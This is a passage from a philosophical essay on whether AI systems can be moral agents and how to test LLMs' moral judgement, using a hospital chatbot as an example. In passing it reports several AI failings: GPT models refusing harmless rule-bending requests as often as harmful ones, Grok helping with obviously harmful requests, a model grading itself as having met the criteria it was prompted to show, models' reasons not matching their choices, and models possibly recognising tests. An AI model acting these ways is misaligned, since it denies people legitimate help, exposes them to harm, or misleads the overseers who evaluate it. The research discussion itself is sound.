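It is a moral agent if, in addition, its actions can be good or evil. It does not need free will, mental states or responsibility, so animals and organisations can qualify too.

In *Moral Encounters of the Artificial Kind*, Tollon (2019) checks simple cases for the three properties. He uses a level of abstraction that Floridi and Sanders proposed, limited to what a video camera could record in thirty seconds. A rock has none of the properties. An email filter has all three, because it takes in messages, sorts them without the user's help, and changes how it sorts as it learns what the user wants. It is hard to see how thirty seconds of video would show a filter changing its rules, and Tollon concedes in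 a footnote that this level may be wrong for moral agency.

Floridi and Sanders judge an agent's conduct by setting a threshold on its observed features. The agent is morally good if all its actions respect the threshold, and evil if any action violates it. Suppose a pump gives a patient painkillers, the observed feature is the hourly dose, and the threshold is 10 milligrams. The pump is good if it never exceeds 10 milligrams, and evil if a loose wire makes it give 11 even once. An engineer could use this as a safety check. But a nurse who keeps to the limit while stealing from the patient's purse would also count as good, because only the dose is observed. We could observe more features, but then we would have to agree on which ones matter, and Johnson would want to include the agent's intentions.

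Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf raise a related problem in *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* by comparing the user's level with the designer's. A user sees only what a program does, while its designer also sees the table that controls it and knows whether the program can modify that table. Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf conclude that a program that cannot modify its table is not a moral agent, and that its designer is fully responsible for what it does. The same program could therefore count as a moral agent at the user's level but not at the designer's. Floridi and Sanders accept that moral agency depends on the level, so they need to explain why an assessor should stop at the user's level.

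Floridi and Sanders distinguish being accountable for a harm, which only means being its source, from being responsible for it. An eight-year-old who hurts someone is the source of the harm, but her parents do not judge her as they would an adult. Similarly, people can identify a machine as the source of an evil and reprogram it, but Floridi and Sanders think it would be "ridiculous to praise or blame" it.

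They agree with the discontinuity approach on that point. The moral agents in their theory need not act for moral reasons or bear responsibility. A discontinuity thinker could accept everything they say about the email filter and object only to their choice of words, so their theory does not establish the strong claim without changing what "moral agency" means.

Harm can also emerge when many people and programs each do something harmless. For such cases, *Faultless responsibility* (Floridi, 2016) proposes that every agent in the network that helped cause the harm should by default bear full responsibility, whatever it intended. The proposal draws partly on strict liability, the legal rule that can make people liable without fault. Its main purpose is to get better results from the whole network, and only secondarily to give individuals what they deserve. Because the scheme ignores intentions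 by design, including a program in it is no evidence that the program is a moral agent.

### The problem of other minds

Tollon thinks that Floridi and Sanders stop too early, and that machines could be responsible as well. He begins by attacking theories that require inner states, such as Johnson's intendings to act:

1. Nobody can observe another person's mental states. We infer them from behaviour.
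2. If moral agency required inner states that we could verify, we could not show that human beings are moral agents.
3. Any acceptable theory must count human beings as moral agents.
4. So a theory of moral agency should use criteria that people can observe, and a machine that meets them is a moral agent too.

The second step is true, but Johnson requires an agent to have certain states, whether or not anyone can verify them. Similarly, a defendant's guilt depends on whether she committed the burglary, not on whether she left fingerprints, even though jurors must rely on such evidence and can never be completely certain.

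Tollon adds that the inner states are redundant, since ignoring them would not change how we recognise and assess adult humans in practice. That may be true, but behaviour is better evidence of inner states in humans than in machines, because similar behaviour in two adults probably has similar causes.

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how much this matters. In its simplest form:

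new odds of moral agency = old odds × (probability of the behaviour if the system is a moral agent ÷ probability of the behaviour if it is not)

Suppose the chatbot apologises for giving out an address, and that a moral agent would apologise in 95% of such cases. If a system without moral agency would apologise in 90% of them because its training data were full of human apologies, the apology multiplies the odds that the chatbot is a moral agent by only about 1.06. If developers had not trained the chatbot on apologies, and a system without moral agency would then apologise only 1% of the time, the apology would multiply those odds by 95. So the more directly developers train a machine to behave like a moral agent, the less we can learn from its success about whether it is one. That success isn't evidence against moral agency either, since it barely changes the odds.

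Someone could grant all this and still treat the machine as a moral agent. Behdadi and Munthe (2020), in *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency*, describe such a proposal by Linda Johansson. She allows that moral agency may require mental states, but says we should treat anything that shows the usual signs of them as if it had them. Behdadi and Munthe add an argument from caution, that it is better to include some machines that are not moral agents than to exclude some that are. This caution seems better suited to deciding which machines are moral patients. If we protect a machine that cannot suffer, we waste some effort, but if we blame a machine that is not a moral agent, the people who built it may escape blame they deserve.

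Tollon defends machine responsibility by comparing machines with psychopaths. Psychopaths may feel no guilt and may not improve after punishment, but courts hold them responsible and imprison them, which protects everyone else. He suggests that we could hold a machine responsible in the same way and "punish" it by reprogramming it or switching it off. But we can protect people from something without holding it responsible. Health officials, for example, quarantine travellers with infectious diseases but don't blame them for being ill. Tollon also admits that psychopaths may not be responsible for what they do, and if they aren't, the comparison doesn't support holding machines responsible.

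Replying to Fossa by name, he argues that the line between human and artificial moral agents relies on the fact that only humans have been moral agents so far, which guarantees nothing about the future. This is a fair reply to anyone who says that machines can never be moral agents. But Fossa drew the line because people set and question their values, not because of history.

### Storms and sums

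In 1980 the philosopher John Searle observed that nobody expects a computer simulation of a rainstorm to leave them drenched. A discontinuity thinker can similarly say that a simulation of a conscientious nurse has no conscience, however detailed it is. Functionalists have a counterexample in calculation. When a computer simulates a clerk adding 17 and 25, it gets 42, and it has really added them.

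A forecaster's computer reproduces the pattern of a storm but contains no rain, so it makes no one wet. Addition requires no such ingredient, so anything that goes through the right steps is adding, whether it is made of beads, gears or transistors. Whether a good enough simulation counts as moral agency therefore depends on whether moral agency requires an ingredient that the simulation leaves out.

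Simulating some parts of moral agency is probably the same as doing them. Applying a rule to a case, noticing that two duties conflict and comparing the harms of two options all look like calculation, and simulating a calculation means carrying it out. If Semler is right that moral agency does not require feeling, the same may be true of everything else involved in acting for moral reasons. If Véliz is right that a moral agent must have felt pleasure or pain, a simulation that has felt neither is not a moral agent.

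Accountability for one's actions fits neither comparison very well. An actor who promises on stage to repay a loan owes nobody any money, even if he says exactly what a sincere borrower would say, because he has made no commitment that others can hold him to. When a hospital's chatbot promises a patient compensation, the patient can hold the hospital to it, but it isn't clear what holding the chatbot to it would involve.

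The comparison with calculation also supports less than the strong claim. A loudspeaker that plays recorded answers to a list of sums gives the same answers as a calculator, but it isn't adding. Simulated addition is real addition because of how the computer gets the answer, whereas simulated moral agency covers behaviour of the right kind however the machine produces it. Tollon starts from functionalism proper, which defines a mental state by its role in a system, but then requires only behaviour and reactions equivalent to a person's. The loudspeaker would pass a similar test for arithmetic if the test included only the recorded sums.

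The strong claim therefore fails as a claim about behaviour, even by functionalist standards. This leaves a narrower claim, that a machine would be a moral agent if its behaviour came from the same kind of organisation as a moral agent's. A discontinuity thinker could accept this, because the approach does not rule out that someone could build such a machine.

### Ten criteria for a simulation

Brophy (2025), in *Black Box Deployed*, makes the modest claim about systems built on LLMs. He assumes that they have no consciousness, genuine understanding or human-like intentions. He also sets aside the question of responsibility, which he thinks probably lies with designers, companies or regulators. What matters for deployment, in his view, is whether a system reliably acts much as a human moral agent would. Older standards such as full transparency suited programs with explicit rules that an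 engineer could read. An LLM's processing is spread over billions of parameters, so he proposes ten criteria that mostly concern what people can observe:

- Moral concordance: its outputs fit widely accepted moral principles.
- Context sensitivity: it adjusts to the morally relevant details of a situation.
- Normative integrity: it keeps to a defined set of values and resists biases in its data.
- Metaethical awareness: it acknowledges reasonable moral disagreement and the limits of its own knowledge.
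- Systemic resilience: it continues to behave well under attack, strain or unexpected input.
- Trustworthiness: its record on the other criteria justifies relying on it.
- Corrigibility: people can correct or retrain it effectively.
- Partial transparency: it gives people useful insight into its decisions.
- Functional autonomy: it can do morally important tasks without constant supervision.
- Moral imagination: it responds well to new dilemmas and can criticise bad norms.

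Brophy illustrates them with an imaginary driverless bus that runs on an LLM. In one scenario, its brakes fail and it can swerve left into five students who are crossing illegally, or right into a woman and an infant in a stroller, who are where pedestrians are supposed to be. In his sample explanation, the bus gives minimising casualties as its priority, so it swerves right, where there are two people instead of five. When Brophy put the scenario to ChatGPT-4o in July 2025, it answered that the bus should swerve left into the students because people who break traffic rules accept more risk.

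It is hard to say whether this answer passes. Moral concordance requires only that the answer fall within the range people could reasonably defend, and some people would defend it. Normative integrity, as Brophy applies it to this case, means consistently trying to reduce harm, so hitting five people instead of two looks like a failure. For partial transparency, the model gave a clear reason, but it could have given an equally clear one for swerving right. On corrigibility, the model wrote that an oversight board could change its priorities, but nobody tested this by retraining it.

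The model's output also listed corrigibility and trustworthiness as criteria it had met, the same two qualities it had been prompted to demonstrate. An assessor should give this kind of self-assessment no weight.

Brophy acknowledges that an LLM may make up its explanation after producing an output. He calls such an explanation "sound confabulation" if it justifies the output well, and points out that people often find their reasons afterwards too. A good justification can help a review board decide whether a decision was acceptable. He thinks it can also help with debugging, but this is more doubtful, because an explanation unconnected with the real cause could send engineers looking for the wrong fault.

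He expects critics to call this "moral fakery", like an actor playing a virtuous person. He accepts the comparison, provided that the actor reliably does what a virtuous person would do. That is a demanding condition. We trust a kind person in unfamiliar situations because we expect her concern for others to guide her there too. Before trusting an actor, we would want to know which situations he has rehearsed. The modest claim is therefore reasonable for a machine in situations people have tested, and it gets weaker as the machine moves beyond them.

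### The halting problem

The bus has less than a second to choose. Passamonti (2024) argues in *Why Machines Can’t Be Moral* that some machines might never finish choosing and therefore cannot be moral agents.

He relies on a theorem, published by Alan Turing in 1936, that no program can work out, for every program and every input, whether the program will stop or run forever. Suppose there were such a program, H. Someone could then write a program, D, that uses H to predict whether a given program will stop when it runs on its own code, and then does the opposite of the prediction. When D runs on its own code, it runs forever if H predicts that it will stop, and stops if H predicts that it will run forever. H is wrong either way, so no such program can exist.

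Passamonti applies this to machines that have learned their moral principles from data. His example is a military drone with three commitments: to destroy military targets, especially aircraft, to minimise collateral damage, and to respect international law. It is on its way to bomb an airbase when civilians gather there, perhaps as human shields. The drone has to work out whether the strike is still consistent with all three commitments. The argument runs as follows:

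1. A moral agent must be able to reach a new decision in every situation, and in time.
2. Because of the halting problem, no checking machine can guarantee that the drone's program will reach one.
3. The drone might therefore bomb the base only because it is still calculating.
4. So the drone is not a moral agent.

The second step misapplies the theorem. Turing showed that no single checker works for all programs, but programmers can often prove that a particular program stops. The easiest way to make sure is to add a time limit. For example, the drone's program could have to stop after half a second, and the drone would turn back unless the program had approved the strike. The same is true of programs that learn from data. An ordinary LLM performs a limited number of operations for each token, and its operators can limit the number of tokens.

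Passamonti could reply that a timer produces an output, not a decision. He says that an agent that lets an earlier plan continue because it failed to decide is not acting morally. But then his objection is that the drone may run out of time to think, which can also happen to people. He says a human operator would always decide, even if only to carry on. Some operators would freeze, though, and others would still be arguing with a superior when the bomb fell. If their inaction counts as a decision, the drone's should too. If it doesn't, the first step excludes human beings from moral agency.

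He also concedes that the drone may well reach many decisions, and that the only problem is that nobody can be sure beforehand that it will. We often can't be sure whether a friend will make up her mind, and this hardly shows that she is not a moral agent. Defenders of the discontinuity approach should not use this argument. It is still a useful reminder that somebody has to choose what the drone does when time runs out. In Passamonti's example the drone drops the bomb, and that is the fault of whoever designed it that way.

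### Which practices should include machines

Behdadi and Munthe think philosophers should stop asking whether machines are moral agents. They find that people in the debate use many different concepts of moral agency, often without explaining them, and so disagree less than they think. The debate also does little to help anyone who has to decide what to do with a machine. Behdadi and Munthe propose asking instead how far people should include machines in practices that normally assume moral agency, such as sharing responsibility for a task.

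A hospital could answer this question one practice at a time. Staff can ask the chatbot why it refused a caller and check whether the reason is good without needing a theory of moral agency. But to authorise the release of a patient's records, the hospital needs someone who will have to answer for a mistake. Behdadi and Munthe suggest that for very advanced machines we might look at how we treat children, whom we hold responsible for more as they develop. The comparison is a better fit for a system that learns from correction than for one that stays the same after its release.

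Whether it makes sense to include a machine in the practice of blame still depends partly on whether it can understand blame and respond to it, the question Himma, Véliz and Semler were debating. Behdadi and Munthe still count these arguments as reasons for or against including a machine. Their approach often lets an assessor decide whether to include a machine in one practice while leaving the others open.

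They also warn of a demarcation problem. There may be no criterion that includes everyone who belongs in a practice and excludes the machines that do not. They are unsure how serious this is. It is probably less serious for moral agency than for moral patiency, because we already excuse babies and people with severe dementia from blame without owing them any less care.

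## How to test a machine's simulation of moral judgement

A hospital needs to know how well its chatbot simulates moral judgement before letting it take part in any practice. Brophy's criteria include context sensitivity and resilience, and researchers have run experiments that measure some of these qualities in LLMs. It makes sense to start with the tests that take the least effort, because a system that fails them may not need the rest.

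### Whether people approve of the answers

The simplest test is to show people a machine's moral judgements next to human ones. Colin Allen and colleagues proposed two versions. In a moral Turing test, judges try to tell which answers came from the machine. In the comparative version, judges pick the more moral answers, and the machine passes if they pick its answers at least as often as the human's. Allen and colleagues added the second version because judges could identify a machine in the first by its answers being too good.

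Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, tried both tests on 286 American adults. Each participant read ten pairs of short passages explaining why an act was or was not wrong. The acts ranged from robbing someone at gunpoint to wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. GPT-4 had written one passage in each pair and a university student the other. The researchers had picked the best student answers from a class of 68. They did not tell participants at first that a machine was involved, and only seven guessed.

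For each quality, a participant's score could range from −10, if they judged GPT-4's passage better every time, to +10, if they judged the student's better every time. The median was −3 for intelligence, −2 for rationality and −1 for virtue, fairness and trustworthiness. Participants saw no reliable difference in compassion. Aharoni and colleagues call the overall effect large, but their statistic measures how consistently participants favoured GPT-4, not by how much. The overall median was −1.4, so a typical participant preferred GPT-4 by a margin of one or two pairs in ten.

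Once the researchers revealed that a chatbot had written half the passages, 80% of participants identified which ones more than half the time. About 70% mentioned word choice as a clue, and as many mentioned length. GPT-4 passed the comparative test but failed the test of whether people could identify its passages. Neither result is much evidence about its moral judgement, because few people need help to see that something like armed robbery is wrong, and in such cases the participants were mostly comparing how the passages were written.

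In 2025, Dillion and colleagues studied how much moral expertise people see in a chatbot. They compared it with a stronger human opponent, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the column The Ethicist (Scientific American, *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*). The philosopher Joshua May told his university's news site, UAB Reporter (2026), that many ordinary people prefer an AI's reasoning even to Appiah's. May does not think this makes the AI an expert, since advice can sound plausible without any understanding behind it.

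People are also poor judges of whether there is a mind behind fluent text. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, compare seeing a mind in a chatbot's sentences to seeing a face in a cloud. They call this linguistic pareidolia, and suggest that knowing one is talking to a computer may not prevent it.

The hospital can still learn from approval whether callers will find its chatbot convincing. That is useful to know, but being convincing is as much a hazard as a merit. If the chatbot wrongly refuses a caller, a bad explanation will probably lead someone to complain, while a good one may let the mistake go unnoticed.

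### Whether the answers stay the same when they should

The next check is to ask the same question in different ways. UAB Reporter describes research in which models sometimes gave opposite answers to identical questions depending on whether they had to choose from a list or reply briefly in their own words. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* notes that a model may also tend to pick whichever option comes first, or one with a label such as "A", whatever the option says. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* describes models as brittle and inconsistent when they have to apply conflicting values.

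An average can hide the effect of option order. Suppose an assessor asks the hospital's chatbot whether to release an address, and it chooses "release" in 70% of runs when that option comes first but in 40% when it comes second. Swapping the options changes the result by 30 percentage points, even though their order is irrelevant to whether the address should be released. The average of 55% hides this change and makes the decision look like a close call.

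People have biases of this kind too, so a fair test compares the machine with people on the same questions. Cheung, Maier and Lieder made this comparison in a 2025 *PNAS* paper and found that LLMs' moral decisions showed stronger cognitive biases than people's. A hospital gains little by replacing a biased clerk with a more biased chatbot, even if the chatbot gives better explanations.

The philosopher Seth Lazar, whose lab tests LLMs, divides stability into several parts in a 2026 essay, *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* A consistent model gives the same answer to the same question, and a robust one also keeps its answer when morally irrelevant details change. A coherent model's answers to different questions make sense together. Lazar thinks coherence matters most, because an LLM can easily invent a justification for either side of a single case.

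He and two colleagues, Elena Ajayi and Angelica Chowdhury, measured coherence with "ladders" of seven statements, each describing more of some good or bad thing than the last. A ladder might run from curing one patient to curing a thousand. A model had to choose between the statement on each rung and an unrelated statement, and a coherent model should choose the rung more often the better it is. They used 100 ladders, 30 unrelated statements for each, and 20 repetitions, for a total of 420,000 choices per model.

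The best models scored between 70% and 80%, and a base model, trained only to predict text, scored 10%. Yet when comparing the rungs with each other, the models put them in the expected order about 97% of the time. They could tell that curing more patients is better, but their choices did not always reflect this when they were offered something else. Some of the apparent lapses may be noise. With 20 repetitions, a model that chooses a rung half the time will easily show a rate of 40% or 60% by chance, which could make two neighbouring rungs appear in the wrong order. Lazar also warns that these forced choices do not predict what a model would do in real situations.

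A chatbot that refuses every request gives perfectly stable answers, so assessors also need cases in which the answer ought to change. Pattison, Manuali and Lazar asked models for help in getting round rules. In some cases the rule was unjust, absurd or illegitimate, and breaking it would harm nobody. In others a refusal was clearly justified. OpenAI's GPT models refused at nearly the same high rate in both, so a test that counted only justified refusals would have given them an excellent score. xAI's Grok was just as undiscriminating, but it tended to help, even with many requests that were obviously harmful. Claude and Gemini were better at telling the cases apart.

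### Whether the reasons fit the choice

*Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that tested the moral competence of LLMs. All but one tested the models' verdicts, and 52 compared them with a reference answer, such as a crowd's opinion or an expert's. Only 33 asked the models to justify their choices.

Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026), in *Discerning What Matters*, use an example from mathematics to explain the weakness of testing a model by how well it predicts people's moral verdicts. A program that perfectly predicted how people answer arithmetic questions would also reproduce their mistakes, such as the belief that division always makes a number smaller, so nobody would call it good at arithmetic. Similarly, a model that predicts most people's moral verdicts may only have learned what most people say.

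One way to test the reasoning itself is to have experts write down what a good analysis of each case should contain. *MOREBENCH* (2025) had philosophers do this for 1,000 cases. The best models met roughly 60% to 70% of the criteria, weighted by importance, but Lazar points out that nobody had measured how well people would do. When he and Menghang Zhu asked models to write the criteria, as the philosophers had, scores rose as high as 89%. The models' scores on the original task also improved after some ambiguous criteria were tightened.

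The low scores therefore came partly from the test. Lazar concludes that reasoning well about a single written case is "either solved or solvable" for current models. Their performance on such cases is good evidence of what they can write but weaker evidence of what determines their choices, because a model could write an excellent analysis and choose on some other basis.

Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, looked for this gap in 13 models, using the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral reasoning. People at stages 1 and 2 reason from punishment and self-interest; at stages 3 and 4, from social expectations and rules; and at stages 5 and 6, from abstract principles. Each model answered six classic dilemmas in three styles of prompt, and other LLMs assigned a stage to each of more than 600 responses.

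Kasat and colleagues report that 86% of the models' responses were rated at stage 5 or 6. Only about 20% of human reasoning is at those stages, and about half is at stage 4. Telling a model to answer as a moral philosopher made no significant difference. They call this "moral ventriloquism", by which they mean that training has given models the language of mature moral reasoning without the development that leads people to it.

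The high stages are weak evidence for that conclusion. Kasat and colleagues concede that developers may reward the kind of language that stages 5 and 6 describe, so a high score might show only that the model has learned the vocabulary. They also count it as a failure that each model stayed at nearly the same stage across all six dilemmas, and say that a system whose outputs never vary is not reasoning. But the judges assigned the stages, and they can give different outputs the same stage. Someone who thinks carefully about rights in every dilemma would also get the same stage six times.

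Their finding about choices matters more to an assessor. In most models, reasons and choices matched fairly well, but some models, including GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Scout, tended to justify stage 3 or 4 choices with stage 5 or 6 reasons. Kasat and colleagues call this mismatch moral decoupling. It was least pronounced in large models trained to reason at length, such as DeepSeek R1.

In one of the dilemmas, a man called Heinz can save his dying wife only by stealing a drug. A decoupled model might stress the value of human life and then advise him to obey the law. These responses may be consistent, because Kohlberg classified people's reasons, and people at any stage can decide for or against the theft. Someone might value life above everything and still think that theft would eventually endanger more lives. There could therefore be fewer real contradictions than mismatched stages.

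An assessor can test the link more directly without using stages. If the chatbot refuses to give out an address and explains that the caller has not passed the identity check, the assessor can repeat the call with the check passed. If it still refuses, the explanation was at best incomplete. Kasat and colleagues suggest a harder version, in which the most high-minded answer is the wrong one. For example, a caller might appeal eloquently to human dignity while asking for something that would endanger a patient.

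### Whether it notices what nobody points out

A written moral dilemma usually contains only the facts that matter, because its writer has already left out the rest. Kilov and colleagues use "moral sensitivity" to mean the ability to pick out those facts for oneself, and they ran two experiments to see whether models have it.

In the first study, six LLMs and a group of ordinary people responded to 12 published stories. They had to pick out the morally relevant features, weigh them, explain why they mattered, reach a conclusion and identify what further information would help. The researchers kept the best human response to each story. Then 590 people compared the responses in pairs without knowing their source.

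The results give each system a coefficient, β. The chance that a judge prefers the system's response to the human one is 1/(1 + e^(−β)), so a coefficient of zero means an even chance. For picking out relevant features, GPT-4o had a coefficient of 0.33 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had 0.14, or chances of 58% and 53%. No model did significantly worse than people on any of the five tasks.

The second experiment used 12 new stories, which the models could not have seen in training. The researchers removed morally loaded words and mixed the important facts with unimportant ones. Claude's coefficient for picking out features fell to −0.35, which means a 41% chance of beating the human response. Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek's model also did significantly worse than people, and GPT-4o lost its lead. The models still did about as well as people at giving reasons and reaching conclusions.

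This suggests that the models' earlier performance depended partly on the use of published stories. But the second experiment also used new respondents, and most of its judges lived in Britain, whereas most of the first experiment's judges lived in North America. It also included answers by professional philosophers, which the judges did not rate above those of ordinary people. Perhaps philosophical training does not help with everyday problems. If it does and the judges could not tell, their preferences among the models are also weak evidence of which model answers better.

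The result is also out of date. Lazar, who worked on both experiments, has since tested models on 1,000 cases. His team recorded which features each model identified in a clean version of a case, then added irrelevant details, distracting material or a surrounding chat. Current models identified much the same features after these additions. A very small model failed completely, which shows that the test can detect failure.

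Lazar reports that models now beat people, including philosophers, at picking out the morally relevant features of written cases. The experiment with distractions supports a narrower conclusion, because it compared each model only with itself on two versions of a case. A model that missed the same important fact in both versions would have passed. Lazar also acknowledges that whoever reduces a real situation to fewer than 500 words has already picked out most of what matters morally. His lab has begun testing models on 190 video clips, but has no human results yet for comparison.

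The hospital could make a harder test from its own calls. In a long conversation about appointments, a patient might mention in passing that she is afraid of her husband. Later, a man who knows her date of birth calls to ask when she will leave the building. He says nothing about danger, but a good receptionist who had taken both calls would be worried. The assessor can give the chatbot a record of both calls and check whether it responds to the connection.

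### A standard for moral competence

MINT Research's *Language Model Moral Competence* points out that benchmarks use different definitions of moral competence and so lead to different conclusions about models. In February 2026, Julia Haas of Google DeepMind and colleagues, including May, published a roadmap in *Nature* for improving the tests. They distinguish moral performance (producing appropriate outputs) from moral competence (producing them because of morally relevant considerations). UAB Reporter's account describes three obstacles to telling the two apart.

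The **facsimile problem** is that a model may copy the results of moral reasoning without doing any. LLMs are trained on the standard dilemmas and on what people have written about them, so a good answer to the trolley problem may just repeat that writing. Haas and colleagues call for adversarial questions that are new to the models and that can't be answered well by guessing what the questioner wants to hear. One of their examples involves a very odd family relationship created by artificial insemination.

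Moral judgements can depend on many details of a situation, so test questions should have parts that the assessor can swap, some morally relevant and some not. A competent system's answers should change when the relevant details change and stay the same when only the irrelevant ones do. For example, lying to one's spouse is usually wrong but may be fine if it protects a surprise party, while the day of the week makes no difference. Ten details that can each take two values give 1,024 versions of one story, but software can generate and run them.

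**Moral pluralism.** Reasonable people and whole cultures disagree about some moral questions, and no test will remove the disagreement. Haas and colleagues suggest that the world may need an international effort to write evaluations for different cultures. Snoswell and colleagues prefer to test whether a verdict is reasonable, rather than whether it matches a reference answer, but only ten of the papers they surveyed did so. Testing for reasonable verdicts is fairer to minority views, though it also allows views that most people would find unpleasant. Disagreement is less of a problem for a hospital than for a general-purpose chatbot, because the law and the hospital's own policies settle many of the questions its callers raise.

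May does not believe that current AI systems have moral competence, although he thinks future ones might. Lazar is increasingly confident that current systems can at least analyse single cases. They disagree less than it seems, because Lazar's best results concern the quality of what models write, while May is asking what the answers depend on. Swapping details in a case would help settle their disagreement, because it shows which facts change the answer.

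Even a model that analyses every case correctly might not act on its analysis. Snoswell and colleagues say that LLMs' moral understanding far exceeds their moral behaviour, yet only two of the 69 papers put models in situations where they could act and face the results. The hospital should therefore ask its chatbot whether it would release an address, and also give it a copy of the records system with invented patients to see whether it does. Lazar says that models may recognise when someone is testing them, so the test calls should look like ordinary ones, and staff should compare the results with what the chatbot does in service.

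### Why no list of cases is complete

The philosopher Joris Graff (2024), in *Moral sensitivity and the limits of artificial moral agents*, argues that tests of this kind can never establish full moral competence. He starts from moral sensitivity, the skill that Kilov and colleagues tried to measure. Like several philosophers inspired by Aristotle, he thinks that nobody can write this skill down as a complete set of rules, because some of what matters in a situation is unique to it.

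He imagines a care robot whose patient refuses his medicine. Whether the robot should tell the family depends on whether the patient can decide for himself, and on whether his relatives are caring or overbearing. A programmer could add the rule "tell them if they are appropriately concerned", but would then need more rules for recognising appropriate concern. People can show it through their tone of voice, how often they visit and countless other things, so any finite set of rules will leave something out.

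This argument is persuasive against machines that follow written rules. A machine that learns from examples does not need a complete list, so Graff borrows a separate argument from Ludwig Wittgenstein. Any finite set of examples fits indefinitely many patterns. People mostly continue a pattern in the same way because they share a biology and an upbringing, which Wittgenstein called a form of life. Machines share neither, so a care robot taught to stop a patient from buying bread that contains gluten may instead learn to stop him from buying anything that looks like bread. It would then needlessly stop him from buying gluten-free bread when the shops begin to sell it.

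Graff accepts that a learning machine could in principle do as well as a good person, but he argues that we could not know this beforehand. We judge a person not only by her record but also by her reasons and tone of voice, and when we correct her we can see whether she has understood. With a neural network, he says, we can only add examples and retrain.

LLMs weaken this part of the argument because an assessor can explain a mistake to them in ordinary language, ask them to imagine the patient's point of view, and get a sensible reply. Their training text also contains a great deal about how people live, including what gluten-free bread is for. Graff could answer that such replies, like the chatbot's apologies, are weak evidence. But the assessor can also test the chatbot on new cases where the reason for the correction still applies and everything else differs.

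The rest of his argument holds, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose the chatbot handles 300 randomly chosen past calls without a mistake. If its real error rate were 1%, the chance of this would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. The assessor can be fairly confident that the rate is below 1%, but at 50,000 calls a year, a rate just below 1% would still mean almost 500 mistakes a year. The calculation also assumes that future calls will be like past ones. A new kind of fraud or a change in the law would break that assumption, and more tests on old calls would not help.

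Graff concludes that machines suit limited areas of public life in which we want decisions to be impersonal. His example is triage after a disaster, where many countries already use checklists to decide who gets scarce treatment first. He contrasts this with the Dutch childcare benefit scandal, in which the tax office falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud between 2004 and 2019. Most had made innocent mistakes on their forms, and part of the problem was that officials had too little freedom to consider individual cases. By this standard, the hospital's chatbot could reasonably check a caller's identity, but not decide whether to tell a family about a refused medicine.

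### What a pass or a failure is worth

A failure is usually easier to interpret than a pass. If the chatbot gives out addresses whenever "release" is the first option, it is not competent to handle addresses, however well it writes about privacy. The assessor should still check that the test was fair, since a confusing prompt or an ambiguous marking scheme can cause a failure. A failure also applies only to the version tested. Models change quickly, as the results on distracting details show, so a hospital that updates its chatbot needs to run the tests again.

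Passing a test of moral judgement supports relying on the system in situations like those in the test. The support is stronger if the test used new questions, varied morally relevant and irrelevant details separately, and required the system to act as well as talk. Passing a test that met all these conditions would be good evidence that the system has moral competence, in Haas and colleagues' sense, for the job it was tested for.

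These tests don't settle whether the system is a moral agent. Many people would fail them, because they are swayed by the order of the options, miss what matters and defend their choices with reasons that played no part in making them. We still hold these people responsible, and we often blame them for these failings. So failing the tests does not by itself show that a machine is not a moral agent, though a very thorough failure to respond to reasons would count against its being one.

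Passing these tests does not settle whether a machine is a moral agent, because they do not measure most of what philosophers disagree about. The tests can show that a patient's fear affects what a chatbot does, but they cannot settle whether a moral agent must be able to feel or where its values must come from.

The hospital can use the test results before anyone settles whether the chatbot is a moral agent. It would need them even if the chatbot were one, just as it checks what a newly qualified nurse can do before leaving her alone with patients.

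## What designers have to do

Designers make most of the choices that determine how a hospital's chatbot will perform before the hospital tests it. They choose which tasks it performs without a person, whose standards it follows, and whether those standards are fixed limits or considerations that the system weighs. A machine that is not a moral agent can't take over responsibility for any of these choices.

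### Whether to automate the task

A machine that sorts coins takes over no moral work, because sorting coins involves none. But a driver has to decide how much room to leave a wobbling cyclist and whether to stop for someone waving from the roadside, so whoever automates driving hands over moral work too. The same is true of choosing a child's videos. Fossa discusses driverless cars in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), a joint reply by eight machine ethicists and commentators who mostly write separately and often disagree.

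He sees three options:

1. Forbid research on them and keep them off the market.
2. Ignore the moral side of driving and build cars with no sensitivity to it.
3. Build moral constraints into the way the cars drive.

A car of the second kind could be safe, keeping a perfect distance from everybody, and still drive through a puddle and soak a queue of schoolchildren. Fossa prefers the third option. He considers a car that freezes whenever a situation calls for moral judgement, but such a car would no longer be autonomous, and few people would want one. Handing control back to the passenger defeats the purpose of the car, and there may be no time to do it. Ben Byford, a technologist who hosts a podcast on machine ethics, adds that expecting passengers to stay alert may be too optimistic.

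Designers can also narrow the machine's task, an option that Fossa's list leaves out. A shuttle that follows a fixed route at walking pace will meet fewer moral problems than a taxi. The philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson and the computer scientist Michael Anderson, who build ethical robots together, propose that a machine should not operate on its own in any area where people disagree about how it ought to behave. Read strictly, this rule would keep driverless cars off the road for as long as people disagree about what the cars should do in rare crashes, although human drivers face the same crashes without any agreement. The philosopher Alejandro Rosas suggests that designers should follow the law in such cases.

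Fossa contrasts these cars with Corti, a system that assesses emergency phone calls and gives the operator the likelihood that the caller is having a heart attack. The operator decides what to do. Fossa does not count Corti as an AMA, because it needs a human being to get help to people. On his account, Corti would become an AMA if somebody automated the whole emergency service. Rosas disagrees with this last claim. He thinks that once Corti judged the facts as reliably as a person, it could send ambulances by a fixed rule, much as a cash machine pays out money, and would need no moral reasoning.

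Rosas is right as long as there are enough ambulances. If two people call and only one ambulance is free, somebody must have decided beforehand who gets it, or the system must work it out. Either way the designers face a moral question that an operator used to answer.

Designers face a moral choice even if the operator stays. In an invented example, 20 of every 1,000 callers are having a heart attack. With a sensitive setting, the system catches 19 of them and raises 100 false alarms. With a stricter setting, it catches 15 and raises 20 false alarms. Whoever picks the setting decides whether catching four more heart attacks is worth 80 more false alarms, which may delay help for other callers. Keeping a person in charge therefore reduces designers' moral work but doesn't remove it.

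### Safe machines or moral machines

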